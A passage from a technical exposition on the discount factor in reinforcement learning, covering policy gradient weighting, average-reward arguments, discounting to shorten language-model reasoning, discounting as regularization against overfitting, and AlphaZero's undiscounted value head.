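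One of Thomas's tests shows the effect of omitting the weight. The state moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, whatever the agent does, and the penalty is the squared difference between action and state. The policy's only adjustable parameter is its average action. Without discounting, the best setting is about 0.5, the middle of the range. At γ = 0.5, it is about 0.01, because only the first few states matter. The algorithms with the weight found the discounted optimum, while those without it stayed near 0.5.

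In this test, the versions without the weight acted like methods that maximize average reward. Thomas proved that they follow the average-reward direction under certain conditions, such as when the policy does not affect which states the agent visits. Most policies do affect which states the agent visits, so the proof left open what the update maximizes in general.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the update most policy gradient methods use need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent must take the right action in one state to reach a second state, and the right action there to receive a reward of 1. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two right actions, each controlled by its own parameter, and let p′ and q′ be their derivatives with respect to those parameters.

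| | Change to p's parameter | Change to q's parameter |
|---|---|---|
| With γᵗ | γp′q | γpq′ |
| Without γᵗ | γp′q | pq′ |

The row with γᵗ is the gradient of the discounted return, γpq. The other row is not the gradient of any smooth function when γ is below 1. If it were, the derivative of its first entry with respect to q's parameter would equal the derivative of its second entry with respect to p's parameter, but these are γp′q′ and p′q′. In this example, a small step in that row's direction still raises the return for any γ above 0.

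The update can still lead to good policies, but Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which it leads to the worst one. The agent must use the same action probabilities in every state, and γ is 0. Always choosing action 1 gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, and always choosing action 2 gives −1, 2 and −100. Because γ is 0, the critic ignores the final reward. The update pushes the agent towards action 1 in the first state but twice as strongly towards action 2 in the second, so the agent learns to choose action 2. This policy is worse in both total reward (−99 instead of 99) and immediate reward in the first state (−1 instead of 1). With γᵗ restored, only the first state would count, and the agent would learn action 1. They note that similar examples are possible at γ = 0.99 or higher in long tasks.

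Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular algorithms and found that all of them omit the weight and only one of the papers mentions it. Their proof covers the basic update, summed over episodes that the current policy generates. It does not directly cover the complete updates of PPO, which improves a substitute objective on each batch of data, or SAC, which learns from stored experience.

Leaving out γᵗ is easier to justify if the aim is to maximise the undiscounted score. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) shows that the update without γᵗ equals the gradient of that score plus an error no larger than a constant times 1−γ. On this reading, omitting the weight is correct, because it would be 1 for an undiscounted score, and the error comes from the discounted critic. The constant may be large, however, because the bound grows with the number of states and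 the length of the episode.

### When leaving out the weight helps

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two updates when discounted return was both the goal and the measure of performance. They tested two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with several discount factors, for 12 combinations. Ordinary PPO, which omits γᵗ, still beat the weighted version in 8 of them.

PPO beat the version weighted by γᵗ in 8 cases. To find out why, one experiment used an agent with two policy heads on shared layers. The head that chose the actions learned with weight γᵗ. The other learned with the remaining weight, 1−γᵗ, which grows over the episode, and could affect behaviour only through the shared layers. This agent improved on the weighted version in all 8 cases and roughly matched PPO in 5 of them. Much of PPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training the shared layers on late states.

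They then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, once γᵗ had fallen below 5% (about 300 steps at γ = 0.99). The later rewards barely affected the discounted return, but PPO still learned from them at full weight and did much worse than both other agents in 10 of the 12 cases. Leaving out γᵗ helps when the best behaviour is the same in early and late states, but hurts when it differs.

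*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the usual data collection. Instead of multiplying each update by γᵗ, it corrects for the difference between the discounted and undiscounted state frequencies.

### The separate λ

PPO usually has another decay parameter, λ, which is easy to confuse with γ. It belongs to generalized advantage estimation, a method that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. The method estimates how much better an action was than usual by adding up the TD errors that follow it:

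A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the next TD error, so it relies heavily on the critic. At λ = 1, it equals the actual discounted return minus the critic's value estimate, so it depends less on the critic but has higher variance.

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on the TD errors shrink by a factor of 0.94 per step and add up to about 17. The critic's effective horizon is still 100 steps, because each TD error already contains the critic's estimate of everything that follows. If the critic is exact, changing λ leaves the average of A unchanged, but changing γ changes what A estimates. The critic's horizon can therefore be read from γ alone in a configuration file. Zhang and colleagues switched the method off in their experiments so that λ would not obscure the effect of γ.

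### Whether γ belongs to the goal

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that γ should play no part in defining the goal of an endless task. One policy may have higher values than another in some states and lower values in others. This causes no trouble if the agent can represent every policy, because one of them is best in all states. But a neural network usually cannot represent that policy exactly, so the designers must decide how much each state counts before they can choose the best of the policies it can represent.

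The natural way to average a policy's value over states is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The average value is then r̄/(1−γ), where r̄ is the average reward per step. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on r̄. If two policies earn 1 and 1.2 per step, their average values are 10 and 12 at γ = 0.9 and 100 and 120 at γ = 0.99.

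This seems to contradict the examples in which γ changes the agent's choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two five-step loops. The left loop pays 1 on its first step and the right loop pays 2 on its last. At γ = 0.5 the values are:

| | Average reward | Value where the agent chooses | Average value over the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

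Q-learning compares the values at the point of choice, so in this example it goes left unless γ is above 0.841. The right loop has the higher average value over visited states because an agent that goes right spends time in states just before the reward of 2, where the value is high. Standard algorithms do not maximize this average, so γ still affects what they learn.

Naik and colleagues recommend maximizing average reward directly. Raising γ far enough would also work in theory, by Blackwell's theorem, but the threshold is unknown and many algorithms become unstable when γ is near 1. In a later lecture, *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) presents reward centering as a remedy for the instability, though it leaves the threshold unknown.

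The argument depends on how the designers weight the states. They could instead rank policies by their discounted value from the starting state, which also gives a well-defined objective that depends on γ. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it favours the agent's early time steps, and an endless task may never return to its starting state. Designers who prefer early rewards would have a reason to choose it.

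*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) treats discounting as part of the preferences themselves. From seven axioms of rational choice, Pitis derives a version of the Bellman equation in which the discount may depend on the state and action. The discount may even exceed 1 in places, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

Pitis's example is an endless walk along a cliff with three paths, where the walker can jump down but not climb up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns values to plans that involve jumping. These preferences satisfy the axioms, but no model with three states and a fixed γ reproduces them. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best plans make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

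A fixed γ can still reproduce the best policy and its values if designers choose the rewards to match. The errors are in the values of suboptimal policies, which matters because trained agents rarely act optimally. Pitis's argument supports discounting as part of a goal but gives no special support to a constant such as 0.99 that designers picked to stabilize training.

### Discounts that change during training

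Some designers start with a low γ, which is easier to learn with, and raise it later. The best-known early case is the 2018 training of OpenAI Five, which raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. Nota's analysis later gave such schedules a theoretical basis. The update without γᵗ has the standard convergence guarantees for the undiscounted score if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and 1−γ shrinks at least in proportion to it. The update may still reach only a local optimum, and the guarantees assume exact values and a smooth policy.

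Also in 2018, *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver, described an algorithm that tunes γ as the agent learns. The agent updates its network using the current γ and λ, then evaluates the updated network on new experience with a fixed reference discount. It calculates how a small change in γ or λ would have affected the result and adjusts both to improve it. Because the meaning of a value estimate depends on γ, the network receives γ and λ as inputs.

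With either method, two checkpoints from the same run may have different discounts. If a critic's value estimate doubles between them, the agent may have improved, or the designers may only have raised the discount.

### Language models

When a language model learns by reinforcement, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward often comes only at the end, and answers have a maximum length, so the return is finite without discounting. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, the value with γ = 1 is the probability of a correct answer. Designers want to know and maximize that probability, so critics for language models usually use γ = 1.

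Discounts that are common in games would make a language model's critic almost useless early in an answer. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer 500 tokens away is worth less than 0.01, even if the model is certain to get it right. The discount would also favor short answers, whether or not the designers wanted them.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this preference on purpose to shorten the reasoning that models write before they answer. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its correct answers take L steps on average, then for γ close to 1 its expected return is approximately

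p · (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. In any finite set of policies, such a policy provably has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose one policy is right 95% of the time with 500 tokens of reasoning and another is right 90% of the time with 200. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.9998. At γ = 0.999, its return is 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the policy with less reasoning.

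Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every reasoning token. They did not apply the discount to tokens in the final answer or to the separate formatting reward, because discounting the whole response had lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 percentage point on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of itself kept the model from learning to stop too early. They trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question instead of using a critic, so the discount acted directly on the reward.

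The table shows accuracy and average response length on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Test and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
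| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

On four harder tests, responses from two models with about 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, became 14% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose on three of the tests and fell on the fourth, Olympiad, by 1.2 points for Phi-4 and 0.4 points for Qwen2.5.

The equal accuracy partly results from how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. A suitable γ existed for these models, but designers would have to search again for a new model or task. In separate runs with a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

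### Why a discounted critic does not forecast the score

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in a game that lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and its critic is accurate at γ = 0.99. At the start, the critic outputs 100, but the agent will score 1,000. Halfway through, it outputs 99.3, but only 500 points remain. With 100 steps left, it outputs 63. Multiplying the outputs by a fixed number therefore wouldn't give the remaining score at all three points.

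Ranking two agents by the critic's values can also put them in the wrong order. An agent that earns 1 point per step but always loses after 200 steps has a starting value of 87 and a final score of 200. An agent that earns 0.8 points per step and survives all 1,000 steps has a starting value of 80 and a final score of 800.

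## A lower discount as protection against overfitting

An agent that learns from little data can do better with a training discount lower than the evaluation discount, even with unlimited computing time. The lower discount protects it from overfitting, which means treating chance patterns in the data as facts about the task.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Each leads with equal probability to a rich region, where the reward is 1 per step forever, or to a poor one, where it is always 0. The second action also gives an immediate reward of 5, so it is the better choice. The agent has tried each action twice. By chance, the first led to the rich region both times, while the second led to each region once. If the agent takes these frequencies as the true probabilities, it values the actions at 99 and 54.5 with γ = 0.99 and picks the wrong one. With γ = 0.9, the values are 9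 and 9.5, and it picks the right one. The lower discount factor shrinks the error in the estimated value of future rewards but does not shrink the immediate reward.

### How γ limits the choice of policies

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate transition probabilities from data and compute the best policy as if the estimates were exact, a method known as certainty equivalence. Each agent plans with the training discount γ, and the researchers evaluate its policy in the true environment with the evaluation discount γₑ. The planning loss is how much less value this policy achieves than the best possible one, in the state where the gap is largest.

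In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, a method overfits more easily when it chooses among more candidate functions. Jiang and colleagues show that γ similarly controls the number of candidate policies. They fix the states, actions and rewards, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and count the policies that are optimal for at least one set of probabilities.

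At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). As γ rises, new policies enter the set and none leave it. Once γ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| policies, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This bound requires only that the best available reward is not the same in every state. With two actions, it guarantees only a quarter of the policies, or 256 out of 1,024 in a task with ten states, although Jiang and colleagues describe the result as almost all policies.

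The proof that no policy leaves the set uses a slowed-down version of the environment. If a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition probabilities, it is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in an environment where the agent stays where it is on about 91% of steps and moves as before on the rest. This is because every policy is worth ten times as much in the slower environment at γ = 0.99 as in the original at γ = 0.9.

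The proof that the set becomes so large starts with any policy that takes the highest-reward action in two particular states and builds an environment around it. Following the policy leads permanently to the state with the highest reward, and any departure leads permanently to a state with a lower reward. If those rewards are 1 and 0.5, and departing gives 0.9 more reward right away, following the policy is still better for any γ above 0.64.

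### The bound on planning loss

Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, and has n samples of what follows each pair of state and action. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

planning loss ≤ R_max · (γₑ−γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)) + (2R_max / (1−γ)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ.

The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon when the model is exact. It equals R_max times the difference between the effective horizons at γₑ and γ, so it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with an inexact model. It grows with the square of the training horizon and with the number of candidate policies, and it shrinks with more data. Raising γ therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, so their sum can be smallest at an intermediate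 γ.

For ten states and two actions, with γₑ = 0.99, R_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and |Π| at its maximum of 1,024, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.9 when there are about 10,900 samples of each state-action pair. With 25 times as many samples, the minimum moves to γ = 0.98.

The bound is also loose. No policy in this example can lose more than 100, the highest possible value, yet the bound's lowest value over γ is 95 with 10,900 samples per pair and 75 with 25 times as many. With only 25 samples per pair, its lowest value is 99.7, at γ = 0. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on tasks of this size, the largest data sets averaged 25 samples per pair, and a typical task had losses below 5. Those losses were averaged over all states, which is a milder measure than the loss in the worst state. The bound explains why the best γ should rise with the amount of data, but designers cannot use it to pick a value.

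Counting the policies that could be optimal helps only when the agent knows the rewards, because any policy can be optimal at any γ if the rewards can vary too. So Jiang and colleagues derive a second bound from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. This complexity rose with γ on average over 10,000 random tasks, but they did not prove that it always does.

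### Tests on random tasks

The main experiment used 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, and average rewards were between 0 and 1. For each task, Jiang and colleagues generated data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with ten random actions. They then planned with 11 discounts from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated each resulting policy at γₑ = 0.99.

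The best γ, averaged over tasks and data sets, rose with the amount of data but stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. These values correspond to horizons of two to three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100. The best γ also tended to rise with the amount of data within almost every task.

A related test showed a pattern typical of overfitting. The value of the planned policies kept increasing with γ when the researchers evaluated them in the estimated model, but in the true environment it peaked at a lower γ and then fell.

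Such low discounts may be specific to these tasks. Each action can randomly move the agent to any of half the states, so its effect on the agent's position fades within a few steps and a short-sighted policy loses little reward. In a maze, where one wrong turn can matter for a long time, the same discounts could be far too low.

Designers can choose γ by cross-validation. They divide the recorded transitions into three parts, plan with each candidate γ on a model built from two of them, and evaluate the resulting policy at γₑ in a model built from the third. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and keep the γ with the highest average value. In 10,000 random tasks, this procedure came close to the best of three fixed discounts (0.3, 0.6 and 0.99) at every data size, while none of the three did well across all sizes. The procedure is not fully reliable, because the evaluation model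 also comes from limited data and can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

The same pattern appears when the agent has an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, an algorithm that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on a benchmark called RockSample. They limited the search depth instead of lowering γ. An intermediate depth earned the most reward whether UCT simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision, and the best depth grew with the number of trajectories.

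### A penalty on squared values

Many agents have no model of the environment and train a critic directly. For this case, *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that TD learning at the lower discount γ is the same as TD learning at γₑ with a particular regularizer. A regularizer is any change to training that discourages overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

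One TD update changes the critic's weights by

α (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) ∇V(s),

where α is the step size and ∇V(s) is the direction in weight space that raises V(s) fastest. Taking out a factor of γ/γₑ gives

α(γ/γₑ) · ( (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ/γ)V(s) ) ∇V(s).

The next state's value now has the weight γₑ, but V(s) has a weight slightly above 1. Splitting that weight into 1 and the remainder, (γₑ−γ)/γ, gives

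α(γ/γₑ) · [ ( (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) ) ∇V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ) V(s)∇V(s) ].

The first part in the square brackets is an ordinary TD update at γₑ with rewards multiplied by γₑ/γ. The second part is the gradient of λV(s)², where

λ = (γₑ−γ) / (2γ).

The two procedures therefore make the same change at every step. If they start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order, they produce the same critic.

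For γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, the rewards grow by 10%, the step size shrinks by 9%, and λ, the penalty's weight when the main loss is half the squared TD error, is 0.05. If γ is 0.5 instead, λ is 0.49.

A penalty of 0.05 has a large effect over a long horizon. With a steady reward of 1 per step, the scaled reward is 1.1, so a critic at γₑ = 0.99 would learn a value of 110 without the penalty. With the penalty, training settles where the TD error, 1.1 − 0.01V, equals the penalty's gradient, 0.1V. This gives V = 10, the same value the original reward has at γ = 0.9.

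The penalty on squared values resembles L2 regularization, which penalizes a network's squared weights. In a table with one weight per state, the two have the same form if every state appears equally often in the data. Otherwise, the penalty on squared values weights each state by its number of visits. Amit and colleagues conclude that rarely visited states get less regularization and states missing from the data get none. But in a table, the TD errors are also weighted by visits, so the penalty is equally strong relative to the data in every visited state. An L2 penalty is relatively stronger in rarely visited states, where the risk of overfitting is greater.

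### Grids and simulated robots

Amit and colleagues first tested the method on 4×4 grids. Each grid had a randomly placed goal with an average reward of 1, and the other cells had average rewards between −0.5 and 0.5. The critic had to estimate the values of a random policy at γₑ = 0.99 from trajectories of 50 steps. Over 1,000 grids, lowering γ reduced the error considerably when there were few trajectories, and an L2 penalty helped about as much.

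A critic trained at a lower discount can estimate values at 0.99 better than one trained at 0.99. One likely reason is that the rewards in these grids average only about 0.06 per step, so the offset shared by all states is about 6, and shrinking the estimates towards zero does little harm. It would do far more harm if the average reward were much higher. Amit and colleagues also measured how well the critic ranked the states, which a shared offset cannot affect, and found similar benefits from a lower discount.

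With 400 samples, a lower discount helped less as the samples became concentrated on fewer states and actions. It also helped less when mixing was fast, meaning that the agent's position soon stopped depending on where it started. A short trajectory then represents the whole task fairly well, so the critic needs less regularization. L2 regularization lost its advantage under the same conditions.

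In another experiment, agents could improve their policies over five rounds of data collection. Lowering γ worked about as well as adding an L2 penalty, and using both could work considerably better than either alone.

The larger tests used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience. Amit and colleagues trained 20 agents per setting and judged them by undiscounted reward over 1,000 episodes each. Discounts near 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, but lower discounts were generally better with less experience. They give the example of Ant, a four-legged robot, at γ = 0.8, which gives a horizon of five steps.

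Results varied widely between robots. In some tasks an L2 penalty on the critic helped less than a lower discount, and in others it helped more, especially with very little data. Amit and colleagues recommend tuning γ separately for each task and amount of data.

### Mixing every transition with one distribution

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, return to agents that plan with an estimated model. They prove that lowering the discount leads to the same policy as keeping γₑ and changing the model. In the changed model, the agent moves as the data predict with probability 1−ε. With probability ε it lands in a state drawn from one common distribution, whatever its current state and action. The two methods agree when

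ε = (γₑ−γ) / γₑ.

For γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, ε is 1/11, so the agent plans as if each step had a 1 in 11 chance of moving it to a random state.

The proof needs only the Bellman equation. In the changed model,

Q(s, a) = r + γₑ(1−ε) E[V(s′)] + γₑε v̄,

where v̄ is the average value of a state drawn from the common distribution. Since v̄ does not depend on s or a, the last term adds the same constant to every reward, and in an endless task such a constant doesn't change the best policy. What remains is the Bellman equation with the discount γₑ(1−ε), which equals γ.

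The result holds for any common distribution, but it applies only to the policy, and the values differ. With a constant reward of 1, an agent that sometimes lands in a random state still has a value of 100 at γₑ = 0.99, while the value at γ = 0.9 is 10.

If the discount factor is read as the probability of surviving each step, lowering it adds a risk of death at each step. Treating this added risk as a chance of relocation instead leads to the same choices. Either way, the agent's actions seem to affect the future less than the data suggest.

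A Bayesian prior is another way to mix data with an assumption. It works like a number of imaginary observations that the agent adds to the real ones. If the agent has tried an action c times in some state and adds m imaginary observations, the assumption makes up m/(c+m) of the resulting estimate. Usually m is fixed, so this share shrinks as real data accumulate. With a lower discount the share is ε for every action, however often the agent has tried it, so m must grow with the data:

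m = c · (γₑ−γ) / γ.

The table compares a discount of 0.9, where γₑ is 0.99, with a fixed prior of ten imaginary observations.

| Times tried | Imaginary observations at γ = 0.9 | Their share | Fixed prior | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 10 | 1% |

Rathnam and colleagues therefore say that a lower discount most strongly regularizes the actions the agent has sampled well. An action tried 1,000 times needs little correction but gets 100 imaginary observations, while an action tried ten times gets only one. This fits Amit and colleagues' finding that a lower discount helps less when the data are uneven.

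### A separate correction for each action

As a remedy, Rathnam and colleagues set ε separately for each pair of state and action. They mix the estimated transitions with a uniform distribution over all N states and choose the ε that minimizes the expected squared error of the result:

ε* = K / (K + c), where K = Σ T(1−T) / Σ (1/N − T)².

Here T is the true probability of reaching each state, and both sums run over all states. Suppose there are ten states and an action leads to either of two with equal probability. Then K is 1.25, so ε* is 0.2 after five tries and 0.012 after 100. If the action always leads to the same state, K is zero and the estimate needs no correction.

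The agent has to estimate T, and this can go wrong when data are scarcest. Any action looks deterministic after a single try, so the formula gives ε* = 0. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) reduce the problem in their experiments by drawing many plausible versions of T and choosing the ε that works best across them.

They tested the method on Jiang and colleagues' random tasks, a version of the grid task, and River Swim. In River Swim, an agent can drift left to a small reward or swim right against the current to a larger one. Over 5,000 data sets, a fixed prior led to clearly better policies than a lower discount in the random tasks and River Swim, and did about as well on the grids. Without any tuning, the separate corrections beat the lower discount and either came close to the fixed prior or beat it.

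The common distribution can also be a poor assumption. In River Swim, the two actions push the agent in opposite directions, but a lower discount amounts to assuming they partly lead to the same places. A prior that moved the agent left for one action and right for the other gave better policies than any method with a common distribution.

A more realistic test used a simulator of a slow-growing brain tumour, based on patient data. Each month the agent decided whether to give chemotherapy, and its reward was the reduction in tumour size minus a penalty for treatment. A lower discount and a fixed prior performed about equally well, but both did much worse when ε was badly chosen. Without tuning, the separate corrections came close to the best result of either method. In a version of River Swim with continuous positions, these corrections did better than any single discount.

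The remedy failed when Rathnam and colleagues adapted it to an algorithm that learns Q values directly, without a model. It did worse than using one well-chosen ε for all actions. The adapted formula minimizes the error of each Q value separately, which pushes ε towards 0 or 1. Good decisions depend on the differences between Q values, and estimates of those differences can get worse even as each value gets closer to the truth.

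### When the critic cannot represent the values

A critic may be inaccurate even with unlimited data if its network or formula is too simple to represent the true values. Petrik and Scherrer studied this case on Tetris in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, using an algorithm that estimated values from a standard set of board features. They judged it by the total number of lines it cleared, so the natural evaluation discount was 1. The algorithm cleared a little over 20,000 lines per game on average with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, but only about 4,000 with γ = 1. The best horizon was six to eight steps, even though games lasted tens of thousands of moves.

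Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, which has the same bound as the first term in Jiang and colleagues' result, and an approximation error. The standard bound on the approximation error grows with the cube of the horizon if each step's error is a fixed share of the largest possible value. For example, with γₑ = 0.9 and a share of 1%, the sum of the two bounds is lowest at a training discount of about 0.77.

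Petrik and Scherrer (2008) do not think that smaller standard error bounds explain why a lower γ improves play in Tetris, because the true approximation error can grow only in proportion to the horizon. At γ = 0.999, the standard bounds may be up to 1,000 times too high. They propose sparse rewards as the explanation instead. A Tetris player clears a line only every 2.5 moves on average, while the critic makes an error at every move, so lowering γ should remove more accumulated error than reward.

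This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the worked example, with γₑ = 0.99, the bound predicts a benefit only if the approximation error is at least 0.4/(1−γ). That is about equal to the whole value of clearing a line every 2.5 moves, so the critic would have to be extremely inaccurate.

### Hidden states and unpredictable inputs

Agents often cannot observe everything that matters. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states, then merged states so that an agent could distinguish only eight, six, four, two or one. For each version they computed the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which extending the horizon does not change the best policy. The threshold tended to fall as more states merged, and when all ten looked alike, γ = 0 was enough to find the best policy.

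Part of this effect comes from the assumption that the agent is always equally likely to be in any of the merged states, which look the same. Under this assumption, an action cannot take the agent to a better state within the group. In the original task it might, and a longer horizon could then still be useful.

They also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discounts from 0 to 0.98 and sensors with different amounts of noise. Without noise, the highest discount worked best. With moderate noise, some lower discounts did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

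In a second paper, *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand separate the states that an agent can influence from outside inputs that it cannot. A hospital can decide how to allocate its beds, for example, but not how many patients arrive during a pandemic. They assume that the agent knows how its actions work but has an inexact model of the inputs. The part of their loss bound that comes from the input model is proportional to the model's error, to how much the inputs affect rewards and transitions, and to γ/(1−γ), which is zero at γ = 0.

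Lefebvre and Durand's most telling test uses another cart and pole. The cart received a reward of 0.5 per step in a safe zone in the middle and 1.25 in a high-reward zone on one side. In half of the starting conditions, the high-reward zone stayed in place. In the other half, it changed sides with 90% probability at every step, but in the agents' model it never moved. They trained ten agents at each of five discounts from 0.92 to 0.99. When the high-reward zone stayed fixed, a longer horizon helped the agents reach it. When it kept moving, planning far ahead could be disastrous, because the agents left the safe zone for a reward that was no longer there.

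The best discount can therefore vary within a single task, depending on how well the agent can predict what comes next, so any fixed γ is a compromise.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that when an agent learns only from stored data, a lower discount acts as a regularizer and can also make the agent pessimistic. In this field, pessimism means assigning low values to states and actions that the data barely cover.

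### Interpreting a short horizon

The distant future can matter in a task even when the agent is trained with a short horizon. In the Tetris and Ant experiments, the researchers cared about total undiscounted reward, yet horizons of five to eight steps could work best. An observer who finds a critic with γ = 0.9 should ask how much data the agent had and how well the critic could represent the values. The low γ may reflect scarce data, variance, or the difficulty of learning long-horizon values. Scarce data becomes a more likely explanation if the same designers used a higher γ whenever they had more data.

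The critic's outputs are still values at the lower discount, and no single factor converts them to values at γₑ. Rathnam and colleagues' analysis of this bias implies that, for a fixed policy, the missing amount is

V_γₑ(s) − V_γ(s) = (γₑ−γ) · E[ V_γₑ(s₁) + γV_γₑ(s₂) + γ²V_γₑ(s₃) + … ],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s. It therefore depends on what lies ahead of each state.

| What lies ahead | Value at γₑ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Reduction |
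|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 100 in 1 step | 99 | 90 | 9% |
| A reward of 100 in 10 steps | 90 | 35 | 61% |
| A reward of 100 in 25 steps | 78 | 7 | 91% |
| A reward of 1 at every step, forever | 100 | 10 | 90% |

The reduction applies to losses as well. A penalty of 100 ten steps away lowers the value by 35 instead of 90, so the critic's output understates the danger. States that never appeared in the data are a separate problem, because a table still holds their starting values and a network's output for them depends on what it learned about other states. Unless the critic also has heads trained at higher discounts, the observer needs other information about future rewards to fill in what is missing.

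Designers who choose γ by cross-validation or final score judge it by the policy it produces, and they do not test whether the critic's values are accurate forecasts at γₑ.

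## Game engines that do not discount

Many programs for chess and Go use no discount. A game of chess ends after a limited number of moves and has a single reward, the result, so its return stays finite at γ = 1. The critic then predicts the result, much as a language model's critic at γ = 1 predicts whether an answer will be correct. Its output is easy to read as a forecast, but does not depend on how long a win will take.

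### Training on the final result

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, has one network with two heads. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls them the policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head, which predicts the expected outcome of the game. The value head is AlphaZero's critic.

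In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero's value head learns from the results of finished games. Every position in a game gets the final result z as its training target: 1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 if that player lost. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², where v is the head's output, so the output approaches the average result of games that pass through similar positions.

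Without a discount, a winning position ten moves before mate has the same target as one a hundred moves before mate. A discount would change the target from the game's result, z, to γᵏz, where k is the number of half-moves (single turns by one player) left.

The rules do give delay a small indirect effect. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, or after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's input includes counters for both, so the network can learn that a win is in danger when a limit is near. Silver and colleagues also scored training games as draws if they exceeded a maximum length. An engine therefore gets a better result by winning before a limit is reached, but winning much earlier doesn't improve the result further.

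### How search uses the value

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, with 800 simulations per search in training. Each simulation follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The value head evaluates that position, unless the game is over, in which case the search uses the exact result. The search then averages this value into the running estimate for every move along the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves.

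To choose which move to follow, the search gives each one a score. In the formula that *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* uses for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, the score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the policy head's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total visits to all moves in that position. In a search of 800 simulations, c is about 1.3. In matches, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

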